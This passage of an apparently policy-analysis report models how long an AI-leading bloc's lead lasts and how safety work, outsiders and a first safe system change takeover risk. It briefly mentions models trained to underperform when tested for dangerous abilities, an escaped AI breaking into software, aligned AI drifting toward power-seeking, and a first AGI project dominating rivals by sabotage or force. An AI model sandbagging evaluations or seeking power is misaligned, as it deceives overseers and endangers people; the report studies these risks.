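The ratio is close to 1 when the follower does nearly all its own research, and grows as the follower relies more on diffusion. If the lead is six months and catching up takes 12 months, the ratio is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. At that value, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress before the halt.

The gap, measured in months of the follower's original progress, starts at six. At its original speed, the follower would close the gap in six months, but diffusion fades, so 1.9 months' worth remains at that point. After nine months, 0.7 remains, and the follower is moving at less than a third of its original speed. It covers the last stretch almost entirely through its own research, which runs at a fifth of the original speed, and catches up after 12 months.

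The 12 months is an input to this calculation. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked out how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full model, where research accelerates, diffusion is 81% of the follower's initial progress, and 10.6% of the gap closes each month. Nobody measured either figure. If the starting lag were four months instead of six, the simple formula would put diffusion at 94%, and if it were eight months, at 58%. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes its inputs as targets from a scenario, not as estimates of national capabilities, and the AI Futures Project offered its numbers as examples, in a set of proposals it drafted in about a week.

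The extra time shrinks as the follower relies less on copying. Gan keeps the follower six months behind and keeps its initial speed the same, but replaces diffusion with the follower's own research. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12.0 months to 9.1 when diffusion supplies 61% of its progress, to 7.6 at 41%, and to 6.0, the same as its original lag, with no diffusion. A follower with no diffusion but as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, because it would have more computing power than the leader had when the leader made the same progress.

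For a bloc with a 10% starting risk, 4.4 months of safety work would reduce the risk to 6.9%, and 12 months would reduce it to 3.7%, though the outsider is six months behind across this range. The lag alone is therefore a fairly poor guide to how long the bloc can wait. A foreign laboratory that copies most of its methods leaves the bloc more time than an equally advanced one that invents most of its own. A hidden project with stolen models might fall anywhere in between, depending on how well it could continue without new thefts.

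If the follower's own research stays the same, catch-up takes longer when the bloc makes copying harder. The comparison above is therefore not a reason to let outsiders copy the bloc, since it compares sources of the follower's speed at a fixed lag. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. In Gan's full simulation, halving the diffusion rate adds 2.9 months, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5. Better security against theft and distillation therefore gives the bloc more time, much as restrictions on chip exports do.

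The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing down while rushing to improve security could even lengthen the American lead. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so if they raced ahead, China might steal their most capable systems almost immediately. Gan's model omits this risk, since its follower catches up gradually and never steals a finished system.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

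The bloc might slow down instead of halting. Let its new speed be *v*. The gap now grows by *v* each month and shrinks by *a* + δ × gap, so it moves toward

(*v* − *a*)/δ

If *v* is at least *a*, the follower never passes the leader, because near the front it has nothing to copy and must rely on its own slower research. If *v* is less than *a*, the follower eventually passes the leader unless the leader finishes first.

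With the numbers above, *a* is about a fifth of the leader's original speed, so a bloc could slow by almost 80% without ever falling behind, but it would have hardly any lead left. The catch-up time approaches ln(*v*/*a*)/δ, which is 6.8 months at half speed and zero at a fifth. A bloc that slows by half for a long time therefore keeps only a little over half of its original 12 months for a later complete stop.

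In the accelerating version of the model, the leader must keep at least 0.86% of its computing power in capability research to stay ahead indefinitely, compared with the 50% it uses at full speed. This share is low because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. If the leader keeps only 0.5% in capability research and devotes a quarter of its computing power to safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. If the follower's own research ran at half the leader's full speed, the leader would need to keep 12.5% in capability research to stay ahead.

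Gan's catch-up times are also most favorable at the start of a halt, because the follower's computing power keeps growing. How much safer the leader makes the world depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other.

### Estimates of lead time and risk

Estimates of the lead differ enough to matter. Scher and colleagues guess that the United States would have six months if it stopped alone, while the AI Futures Project estimates 12. In the running example, six months of safety work lowers the bloc's risk to 6.1%, and 12 months lowers it to 3.7%. Scher and colleagues expect a pact between the United States and China to provide a couple of years, which would lower the risk to 1.3% if learning continued at the same pace.

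Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offers a wider range of cases. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by how much political will exists to deal with misaligned AI:

- Plan A relies on strong international cooperation. It allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled approach to very capable AI. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7%.
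- Plan B relies on the United States government, which secures a lead of one to three years.
- Plan C relies on a leading company, which spends a lead of two to nine months on misalignment and then hands the work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily.
- Plan D has little institutional support, and a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power. The essay *The current bottleneck is political will* describes this as roughly today's situation, with perhaps ten people in each company working on such measures, and gives Greenblatt's tentative estimate of the risk as about 45%.
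- Plan E involves almost no effort at all, and Greenblatt puts the risk at 75%.

Greenblatt's numbers are personal judgments, and they aren't independent of the AI Futures Project's, because Greenblatt co-wrote AI 2040. Their agreement on 75% is therefore weak evidence for the figure.

Plans B and C show that the length of the lead depends on the kind of consolidation. A merger of Western companies would remove the pressure from domestic rivals, but it would not obviously lengthen the lead over China beyond the leading company's current one. In Greenblatt's scheme, a lead measured in years requires government support, and a ten-year lead requires an agreement with other countries.

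The plans also provide a rough test of the learning curve. The hazard falls from 0.598 under Plan D to 0.073 under Plan A, or about three halvings. If the ten years of safety work accounted for the whole drop, the hazard would halve every 39 months instead of every eight. Halving every eight months would give 15 halvings in ten years and cut a 45% risk to about 0.002%, thousands of times lower than Greenblatt's 7%.

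The comparison is crude because Plan A differs from Plan D in more than time, and AI keeps advancing during part of the decade. But those differences don't obviously make the curve fit, since more money, more staff and better enforcement should make Plan A safer than extra time alone would. Greenblatt must think either that safety work becomes less productive as it goes on or that it can't reduce some of the danger. An exponential curve may be a reasonable approximation for a lead of several months, but it looks far too optimistic for a decade.

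### How to measure an outsider's lag

One way for a bloc to measure its lead over the nearest outsider is to score both sides' models on the same capability index and find when the leader first reached the follower's current score. The AI Futures Project suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of what AI models can do, as a starting point for governments that want to track the frontier. The project would like the index to include private tests, because companies can tune their models to public ones.

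Such a measurement covers only models that outsiders release or let others test, so it misses secret projects. Companies may also train a model to underperform when someone tests it for dangerous abilities, though the forecasters think auditors could usually detect this. Finally, the lag on a general index can differ from the lag in the abilities that would make an attempt critical. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests an index that focuses on risky abilities, such as automating AI research.

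Even a perfect measurement would give the bloc only its lead time. To estimate the outsider's catch-up time, the bloc would also need to know how quickly the outsider could progress without new American models and methods to copy. Test scores can't show that, because a model trained on another developer's outputs may score as well as one built independently.

### If safety work stalls

As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard. The running example uses the same rate for every month, which could be wrong in many ways. The table gives the bloc's risk under five assumptions, each starting from 10%.

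| How safety work progresses | After 8 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard halves every eight months throughout | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| It halves in eight months, but the next halving takes 16 and the one after that 32 | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Safety work can't touch 40% of the hazard | 7.1% | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| Progress stops after four months | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
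| Learning is a third as fast | 8.0% | 7.2% | 5.1% |

If safety research stops making progress after four months, any lead beyond that adds nothing. If safety work cannot remove 40% of the hazard, the bloc's risk can never fall below 4.1%, and two years of work lowers it only about as far as eight months would under the original curve. These cases differ most at long leads. The plausible range in the table is 5.1% to 8.0% for a bloc with an eight-month lead and 1.3% to 7.2% for a bloc with a two-year lead. Uncertainty about safety research therefore matters most for the ambitious agreements, which are meant to produce the longest leads.

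The bloc will also find it hard to notice that it has stalled. It has to judge its remaining hazard from weaker AI, because it can't make a few critical attempts and count the failures. Progress on weaker AI might continue steadily long after the useful work has stopped.

Slower learning can also make an earlier commitment impossible to keep. In one of Gan's exercises, a regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard at 0.049, a 4.8% risk per month, without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months. At the end of the index, operating AI with no safety knowledge behind it would alone create a hazard 57 times the cap, so meeting the cap takes 5.8 halvings.

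With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the permitted delay. So if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. Gan describes one policy that keeps both if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Under this policy, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late and puts all its spare computing power into safety. Between 57% and 69%, the model doesn't show whether any policy would work. Either figure leaves an uncomfortably small margin for error, given how little anyone knows about how productive safety research is.

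### If safety work needs more capable AI

A bloc that halts also stops producing the stronger systems that safety research may need. *Against racing to AGI* opposes racing but calls this one of the better arguments for it. Results from weaker AI may not carry over to AI with human-level or superhuman abilities, so researchers need stronger AI to study. Capable AI could also do much of the research itself. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and Google DeepMind's approach to safety relies partly on future AI to improve human oversight.

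If this is right, *g* depends on where the bloc halts. The bottom row of the table above could describe a bloc that stops too early, with AI so weak that research on it runs at a third of the normal speed. That bloc would need 24 months to achieve what a bloc with better tools could do in eight. It might do better to keep advancing, halt at a higher level of capability, and use its lead for safety work there.

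In Gan's scenario, a leader that postponed its halt would keep most of its lead. When both countries go at full speed, the catch-up time starts at 12 months and never falls below 9.9, so the leader loses about two months at most by waiting. The bigger drawback is that more capable AI is more hazardous to keep running, and by the time the leader halts, it has already been exposed to risks that earlier safety work would have reduced.

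The AI Futures Project puts the most weight on slowing down late, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI makes every extra month more productive. But in Gan's basic model, which assumes a constant learning rate, earlier months are worth more. A month's pause at the start removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard. The benefit shrinks the later the pause comes, and from month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good, because the AI in use is already dangerous and little of the hazard lies ahead.

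Gan then changes the assumptions to see what would favor waiting. In each case, the lab pauses for 12 months and uses its research computing for safety during that time. The starting risk, if the lab instead continues at full speed, is 75%.

| Learning rate at the top of the index | Safety knowledge that still applies at the top | Best month to start the pause | Risk if it starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
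|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All of it | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All of it | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Tripling the productivity of research justifies delaying a pause only if early knowledge also loses much of its value as AI becomes more capable. Even then, the best timing improves on an immediate pause by only three percentage points. The loss of knowledge does far more damage than bad timing, roughly doubling the remaining risk. An increase much larger than threefold could change this, and people who expect AI to take over alignment research presumably expect a larger one.

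*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* leans toward the later halt, when AI is capable enough for a handoff, in which people leave the work of keeping AI safe to AI systems themselves. Waiting that long probably means running a substantial risk of takeover first. According to the roadmap, accepting some of that earlier risk probably still minimizes the total risk in its Plan C, because it leaves more time to make the handoff safe. A bloc following this advice would use little of its lead at first, and would depend on still having it several months later.

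## Whether the first safe system ends the danger from later ones

A bloc that makes its attempt first and survives still faces whatever the outsiders build afterwards. Its safe system might defend people against a dangerous one, or stop the outsiders from finishing theirs. If the closure probability against each outsider is *c*, an outsider causes a catastrophe only if its attempt would have gone wrong and closure fails, which has probability (1 − *c*)*r*. The total becomes

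total risk = 1 − (1 − *q*) × (1 − (1 − *c*)*r*)^*k*

The next table applies this to a bloc with a 5% risk. The last two columns compare the bloc with a world in which the eight developers never merge, one finishes well ahead of the other seven, and its safe system has the same closure probability.

| Closure probability | Total risk, two outsiders at 10% | Total risk, two outsiders at 30% | Total risk if eight at 10% never merge | Gain from merging, outsiders at 10% |
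|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.1% | 53.5% | 57.0% | 33.9 points |
| 50% | 14.3% | 31.4% | 37.1% | 22.9 points |
| 90% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 16.1% | 9.2 points |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 points |

With no closure, as before, the bloc does more good by working on the outsiders than on itself. When *c* is above about 75%, it does more good by working on itself. At 90%, making the bloc perfectly safe would remove 4.9 of the 6.9 points, while removing both outsiders would remove 1.9.

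A high closure probability, *c*, also weakens the case for merging, because it makes the number of attempts matter less. If the first safe system ends all danger, only the first attempt counts, and merging helps only by making that attempt safer. However, merging may raise *c*, because an unmerged company with rivals three months behind has little time to use its safe system before they finish theirs. If merging raises *c* from 50% to 90%, total risk falls from 37.1% to 6.9%.

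The formula assumes that closure succeeds or fails independently for each outsider. If it instead works against all of them or none, total risk is somewhat lower. The difference is negligible for two outsiders at 10% risk each, but with five at 30% each and a *c* of 50%, total risk is 44.5% instead of 57.8%. Nobody has measured *c*, and the arguments about it concern four different ways closure might happen.

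### Defending against later systems or preventing them

The bloc could use its system to protect everyone from what the outsiders build, without stopping them from building it. The system might, for example, repair the software that an escaped AI would try to break into, or design vaccines fast enough to contain an engineered disease. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends a "Swiss cheese" defense, made of many imperfect layers with gaps in different places. If three layers each stop half of all attacks and fail independently, one attack in eight gets through.

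The same post gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. An attacking AI can break laws that a defending AI has to obey. It also needs to win in only one domain, if that domain is sufficient for a takeover. If there were five such domains, defenders would need about a 98% chance of holding each one to have a 90% chance of holding them all. The post concludes that the balance between offense and defense is uncertain, and that a world with many advanced AIs might be in existential danger even if the alignment problem were solved.

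Rendall and colleagues add that a defending AI that starts out aligned may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. Systems that don't put gaining power first tend to lose influence to those that do. A long contest could therefore turn the bloc's own system into a danger, which would raise *q* as well as lowering *c*.

A more forceful bloc would prevent the outsiders from finishing at all. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project might gain the power to do this. If alignment succeeds, the project's governing board controls its AGI. If AI then improves itself quickly enough (an "intelligence explosion"), the project reaches superintelligence while everyone else is far behind. It could have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. It might disarm other military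 powers without bloodshed, or stop other developers by sabotage, persuasion or force.

Forethought calls these examples speculative. How likely they are depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts, how little the project relies on anyone else, and who is in the bloc. A government can take over a private company that is becoming too powerful. Other countries could threaten a national project with war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until it gave them access to its models. Forethought thinks such pressure is less likely to work against a multinational consortium, which would have more military power and fewer potential adversaries, and could include the whole chip supply chain. A larger bloc may therefore have a higher *c* as well as fewer outsiders.

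The first safe system could end the danger from later ones without ruling the world permanently, by preventing any other AGI from gaining control for the foreseeable future. A comment on the essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* distinguishes this kind of prevention from taking control forever and suggests that it might be much easier.

*Against racing to AGI* doubts that the first developer would have a decisive lead. There may be no single step in capability that gives a developer dominance. A developer at level 30 could perhaps dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A capable state could also erase most of a lead by stealing the model, since observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five would stop a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. A state that can't steal the model might sabotage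 the project or attack its data centers.

Military dominance may be hard to achieve even with a large lead in AI. *Against racing to AGI* considers the view that military strength depends mainly on having many weapons, such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics limits how quickly AI could produce them. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that nuclear deterrents could be protected by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that people can judge what a superintelligence could do, and compare people who try to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

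An intelligence explosion could produce the necessary gap, but it would also make losing control more likely, and a bloc that loses control of its AI has no advantage. In the running example, raising *c* from 50% to 90% is worthwhile only if the bloc's own risk stays below 12.5%. That allows somewhat more risk than 5%, but probably not enough for development at full speed, which the AI Futures Project gave a 75% risk.

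Keeping a decisive lead also conflicts with the safety work that the lead is supposed to make time for. If the bloc halts for eight months and the nearest outsider needs nine to catch up, the bloc has only a month's lead left when it makes its attempt. Unless its system then pulls ahead very quickly, the bloc will have used up the time it needed to stop the others.

### Enforcing an agreement or sharing safety methods

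*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises the concern that, if nobody stops further development, the world will contain more and more AGIs able to improve themselves. The formula supports this concern, since even a defense that almost always works can fail if the number of developers keeps growing. With *c* at 90%, one outsider at 10% adds a risk of only 1%, but ten bring the total to 14% and 50 bring it to 43%.

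The essay's hopeful scenario is instead an enforced moratorium on AGI. Whoever controls the first AGI would ban further development and offer to share its benefits widely, so that other governments would agree, at least formally. The AGI would then enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could make agreements easier by helping to monitor compliance, and perhaps by letting countries make commitments they cannot later break. If so, an agreement backed by a safe system could be stronger than any that governments could enforce today.

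Plan A relies on verification that its supporters consider feasible with simpler tools. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. The initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. A covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. Each side could also hold kill switches for the other's new chips, or build its data centers in third countries so that, if the deal collapsed, a rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

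This case is strongest while dangerous AI requires huge data centers. *Against racing to AGI* makes this point about deterrence by sabotage, but it also applies to agreements. Algorithms and hardware improve without large training runs to inspect, and developers may eventually be able to pass today's frontier without large data centers. A covert project that falls behind the bloc is still a threat if it reaches a dangerous level before anyone finds it.

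*Agreements Have a Clock* describes a pause that becomes harder to enforce over time, even though neither side's AI improves. Computing power continues to grow while both countries pause, so a secret program that starts later catches up faster. The trailing country needs 12 months to match the leader's paused AI if it cheats from the start, 8.6 months if it starts cheating after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The same delay in detecting and responding to a violation is therefore more dangerous later in the pause.

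In the model, monitoring can also deter violations without being able to stop most of them. Governments prefer mutual restraint to a race but would gain even more from a successful secret advance. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to remove the temptation to cheat has only a 32% chance of catching the follower in time. That is enough to deter a government that weighs gains and losses as the model assumes, but one that cheated anyway, through misjudgment or because it valued dominance more highly, would succeed 68% of the time. The agreement's contribution to *c* therefore depends partly on how well its designers understand the other side.

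Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would take effect before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research, because they don't expect developers to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. The treaty therefore doesn't depend on a safe first system, and it would have to restrain outside developers without help from more capable AI.

Outsiders might also become safer by copying the bloc's methods. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom the view that safety discoveries become public goods that benefit even laggards. A method that halves an outsider's risk has the same effect in the formula as closure with a *c* of 50%. A safe system would also be much better evidence that a method works than any paper its designers published beforehand.

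Still, an outsider has to be able and willing to use the method. Competition encourages developers to keep important ideas secret, and an outsider trying to catch up may reject a method that slows it down. *Against racing to AGI* reports that most current alignment techniques are expected to work only up to some level of capability, so a method that made the bloc's first system safe could fail for a more powerful system built two years later.

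This problem also applies to the bloc's own later systems, and the kind of closure in the formula doesn't reduce their risk. With *c* at 90%, total risk rises from 6.9% to 11.5% if the bloc builds a second generation with another 5% risk. Rendall and colleagues fear that early success would make such risks easier to ignore. They compare the situation to nuclear deterrence, which states and societies have come to treat as permanent because it hasn't failed yet.

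### Two closure rules in a simulated race

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leading and following countries each go through the same dangerous stretch of capability, and Gan compares two assumptions about what happens when the first one reaches the end. Under first-arrival closure, the first arrival ends the danger from both countries, for example through a defensive intervention. Under independent closure, the other country continues and adds hazard until it arrives too. In this report's terms, *c* is 1 or 0 for everything after the first arrival. Gan doesn't derive either assumption from the model.

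| What the leader does while the follower races | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Global risk if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with all computing power serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety work | 29% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
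| Uses 0.85% for capability research and 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
| Slows down to stay under a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Does research with models from some months earlier | 87% | 97% |

The 12-month pause with safety work lowers risk by 51 points if the first safe system ends the danger from later ones, but by only five if it doesn't. The pause makes the leader's own AI much safer in both cases. If later systems are still dangerous, though, the follower still has to cross the most dangerous part of the index, and it learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

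Closure also affects which policy is best. If closure is certain, the 12-month pause gives the lowest risk in the table. If it never happens, the best choice is to advance extremely slowly, with 0.85% of computing power in capability research. That policy takes about 47 months and lets the follower catch up just as the leader finishes, so closure could prevent almost nothing. It does best without closure because the follower has had more time to build up its own safety knowledge.

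The two rules differ only in what happens after the first arrival, so the risk at an intermediate closure probability is a weighted average of the two columns. If closure is 90% likely, the 12-month pause leaves a risk of about 36%. The pause leaves less risk than the extremely slow policy only if the probability of closure is above about 42%. Someone who doubts that a safe system could restrain other countries should therefore be wary of a plan that stops for a year and then hurries to finish first.

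If both countries run to completion, what the follower knows about safety becomes far more important.

| What the leader does, with no closure | Follower learns at half the leader's normal rate | Follower learns at the leader's normal rate | Follower learns at half the rate and adopts half the leader's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety work | 94% | 62% | 47% |
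| Uses 7.7% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

In the full-speed race, a follower that learns at half the leader's normal rate and adopts half the leader's progress does exactly as well as one that learns at the leader's full rate. During the pause, the leader moves its research computing into safety and learns much faster, so adopting half its progress helps more. The risk then falls from 94% to 47% without any closure, which is nearly three-quarters of the improvement that guaranteed closure would bring. If outsiders would use what the bloc learns, sharing it could provide much of the safety benefit of a decisive lead without the bloc having to dominate anyone.

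The risk under an agreement also depends on the type of closure. If both countries pause for 24 months while continuing their safety programs, the global risk is 7% under first-arrival closure and 79% under independent closure. Almost all of the difference comes from a follower that resumes development with too little safety knowledge. If the agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, the 7% would fall by 39%, to about 4%. This requirement would presumably matter more under independent closure, where the follower's danger continues after the leader has finished.

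### Delays that let the follower draw level

Two rules in Gan's simulation make the leader safer but raise global risk. A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the current hazard below a limit and moves the spare computing power into safety. A lag on research models makes a laboratory do its research with the AI it had some months ago, so better AI speeds up further progress less. Without the follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. With the follower racing, the ceiling raises global risk from 80% to 97%, and the lag raises it to 87%, even if the first safe system ends all danger from later ones.

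The problem is that the delay comes late. Gan's calibration places three-quarters of the leader's full-speed hazard in the second half of the capability index, so a risk ceiling has little effect while AI is weak and then holds the leader back near the end. The follower has no such rule and nearly catches up. At the closest point, the follower could catch a halted leader in 1.5 months under the ceiling and 3.9 months under the lag, compared with 9.9 months in a full-speed race.

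Two countries are then developing very capable AI at once, one with much less safety knowledge, and the world waits longer for the arrival that would end the danger. The follower causes the catastrophe in 47% of cases under the ceiling and 36% under the lag, up from 13% in the race. The leader's share falls from 67% to 49% under the ceiling and 51% under the lag. This is partly because Gan counts only the first catastrophe, so once the follower has caused one, the leader can't be counted as causing another.

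A fixed limit on research computing spreads the delay over the whole period and does much better. With 5% of computing power going to capability research and 25% to safety, global risk is 41%. These results count against a strict ceiling that binds only the bloc. They have little bearing on one that binds both countries, as AI 2040 proposes, because then the follower could not use the delay to catch up.

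### Spending more time than the lead allows

A bloc can make a similar mistake by waiting too long before its attempt. Suppose two outsiders are nine and 24 months behind, and each needs exactly that long to catch up. Both carry a 10% risk, and the bloc's hazard halves every eight months, as before. The bloc's safe system can protect against an outsider only if it arrives before that outsider makes its attempt.

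| Months of safety work before the bloc's attempt | Bloc's own risk | Total risk, *c* = 90% | Total risk, *c* = 50% | Total risk, no closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 11.8% | 18.8% | 27.1% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 7.0% | 14.4% | 23.2% |
| Just under 9 | 4.7% | 6.6% | 14.0% | 22.8% |
| 16 | 2.6% | 13.2% | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| Just under 24 | 1.3% | 12.1% | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 19.6% | 19.6% | 19.6% |

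With *c* at 90%, the total risk is 7.0% with eight months of safety work and 13.2% with 16. The extra eight months lower the bloc's own risk by 2.5 points, but they also let the nearer outsider make its attempt before the bloc succeeds, when its risk is 10% instead of 1%. If the nearer outsider goes first, the total risk would be 10.9% even if the bloc were perfectly safe.

Acting too late also raises the risk much more than acting too early. Making the attempt at eight months instead of just before nine adds 0.4 points to the total risk, while letting the nearer outsider go first immediately raises the total from 6.6% to 15.1%.

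If the outsider's attempt succeeds, the resulting safe system might protect against later attempts. Suppose it does so 90% of the time, for both the bloc's attempt and the other outsider's. The total risk after 16 months is then 11.1%, below 13.2% but still well above 7.0%. Most of the added risk comes from allowing a developer with a 10% risk to go first when the bloc could have gone first at a risk of about 5%.

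Without closure, waiting doesn't increase the risk in this example, because the outsiders' attempts are equally dangerous whether they come before or after the bloc's. Sixteen months is better than eight whenever *c* is below about 24%. So a bloc has a strong reason to finish before the nearest outsider if it expects its system to end the danger, but no reason to hurry if it doesn't expect its system to restrain anyone.

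The example favors the bloc by assuming that it can act as soon as its system is ready. Building defenses, persuading governments or disabling a rival's program would take time. Suppose the bloc needs six months of remaining lead to reach a 90% closure probability against an outsider, and the probability falls in proportion if less lead remains. Waiting eight months before the attempt would then leave one month to deal with the nearer outsider, and total risk would be 14.1%, compared with 11.8% for an immediate attempt. Total risk is lowest, at 9.6%, if the bloc does safety work for three months and keeps the remaining six months of its lead over the nearer outsider.

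## When lead time matters more than the number of outsiders

A bloc has limited money and diplomatic influence. It could spend them on tighter security, which leaves outsiders less to copy and gives it more months for safety work, or on persuading one outsider to join. Both options lower the total cumulative hazard, so we can compare them by writing that total as a single formula:

*H* = *h*₀ × e^(−*gL*) − *k* × ln(1 − (1 − *c*)*r*)

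The first term is the hazard the bloc has left after *L* months of safety work. The second is the hazard from *k* outsiders, which closure reduces. (The logarithm is negative, so subtracting it adds to the total.)

### How many months equal one outsider

Removing one outsider lowers the total by

*h*r = −ln(1 − (1 − *c*)*r*)

If *h*q is the bloc's present hazard, *M* more months of safety work lower the total by *h*q × (1 − e^(−*gM*)). Setting the two reductions equal and solving for *M* gives the number of extra months that do as much good as removing one outsider:

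*M* = −(1/*g*) × ln(1 − *h*r/*h*q)

If *h*r is at least as large as *h*q, no amount of lead is enough, because safety work can't remove more hazard than the bloc has. The result doesn't depend on the number of outsiders, *k*. Removing one of ten similar outsiders lowers the hazard by as much as removing one of two.

In the running example, the bloc starts with a 10% risk, its hazard halves every eight months, and each outsider has a 10% risk.

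| Safety work already done | No closure | *c* = 50% | *c* = 75% | *c* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never enough | 7.7 months | 3.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 8 months | Never enough | 42 months | 7.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 16 months | Never enough | Never enough | 37.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 24 months | Never enough | Never enough | Never enough | 16.6 months |

The number of months rises down each column because the first months of lead lower the hazard the most, while removing an outsider always lowers it by the same amount (0.051 if closure is 50% likely). With a little over eight months of lead, the bloc's remaining hazard is smaller than that reduction. This takes about 16 months of lead if closure is 75% likely, and 27 months if it is 90% likely.

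Without closure, an outsider poses as much hazard as the bloc did before it began any safety work. Removing one outsider would therefore do exactly as much good as making the bloc perfectly safe, which no finite lead can achieve.

Suppose the bloc has eight months of lead and two outsiders, and can either gain four more months or remove one outsider.

| Closure probability | Total risk now | With four more months | With one fewer outsider |
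|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.2% | 22.0% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 6.1% |

The extra months are the better choice only if closure is more than about 85% likely. Even at 90%, they are better by only half a point, so the choice would probably depend on which option costs less.

The comparison also leaves out the extra lead time that removing an outsider can bring. If lags are random, as in the earlier model, going from two outsiders to one raises the average lead from eight months to 12. With no closure, the longer lead accounts for only 13% of the resulting fall in hazard, but with closure at 90% it accounts for about 61%. If a safe system would probably end the danger, the extra time is often the main benefit of removing an outsider, and a bloc doesn't gain that time by removing a distant one.

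### What changes the exchange rate

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each cell shows how many months of lead time affect risk as much as one outsider does, first for a bloc that has done no safety work and then for one that has done eight months of it.

| Assumption | *c* = 50% | *c* = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 7.7, then 42 | 1.2, then 2.4 |
| The outsider has a 2% risk | 1.2, then 2.4 | 0.2, then 0.4 |
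| The outsider has a 30% risk | Never enough | 3.9, then 10.0 |
| The bloc and the outsider both start at 75% | 4.8, then 13.1 | 0.7, then 1.4 |
| Safety work is a third as productive | 23.1, then 32.9 | 3.5, then 4.4 |
| Safety work can't touch 40% of the bloc's hazard | 19.3, then never enough | 2.0, then 4.4 |

The outsider's carelessness matters as much as the chance of closure, since the formula uses only the product (1 − *c*)*r*. It takes the same number of months of lead to make up for an outsider with *r* = 2% and *c* = 50% as for one with *r* = 10% and *c* = 90%. If *r* is 30% and *c* is 50%, no amount of lead is enough, because the outsider's hazard, even after discounting for the chance of closure, is higher than the bloc's was at the start.

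At a 75% starting risk, extra lead removes more hazard, but the outsider is also more dangerous. With closure at 50% or 90%, the bloc's gain from extra lead grows faster than its gain from removing the outsider.

When safety research is slower, each month of it does less, so a bloc that has done no safety work needs three times as many months to match one outsider. But a bloc that has already worked for eight months also has more hazard left to remove, so the 42 months in the running example fall to 33. The bloc is still worse off, because its own risk is higher.

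### Gaining time by slowing a follower

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates how much a longer lead could reduce risk if the leader spends its pause on safety research and the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Global risk if the leader still pauses for 12 months | Global risk if it pauses as long as it can stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
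| None | 12.0 months | 29% | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
| Its own research runs 25% slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| It copies half as fast | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

Halving the rate of copying lowers global risk by 11.2 points. About 4.4 of those points come even without a longer pause, presumably because the follower has covered less of the dangerous stretch by the time the leader finishes. The other 6.9 come from the longer pause.

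Gan attributes about 10 of the original 29 points to the follower, so making the follower completely harmless would lower risk by at most about 10 points if the leader still paused for 12 months. In this scenario, halving the rate of copying does about as much good as neutralizing the only outsider. A leader with no follower could pause for longer than 12 months, however, which would lower the risk further.

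This result depends heavily on closure. Without it, the 12-month pause still leaves a global risk of 94%, and giving the leader three more months would presumably change that very little. The simulation doesn't account for the cost of each change to the follower or whether it is feasible. Halving the rate of copying might be far harder than slowing the follower's own research by a quarter.

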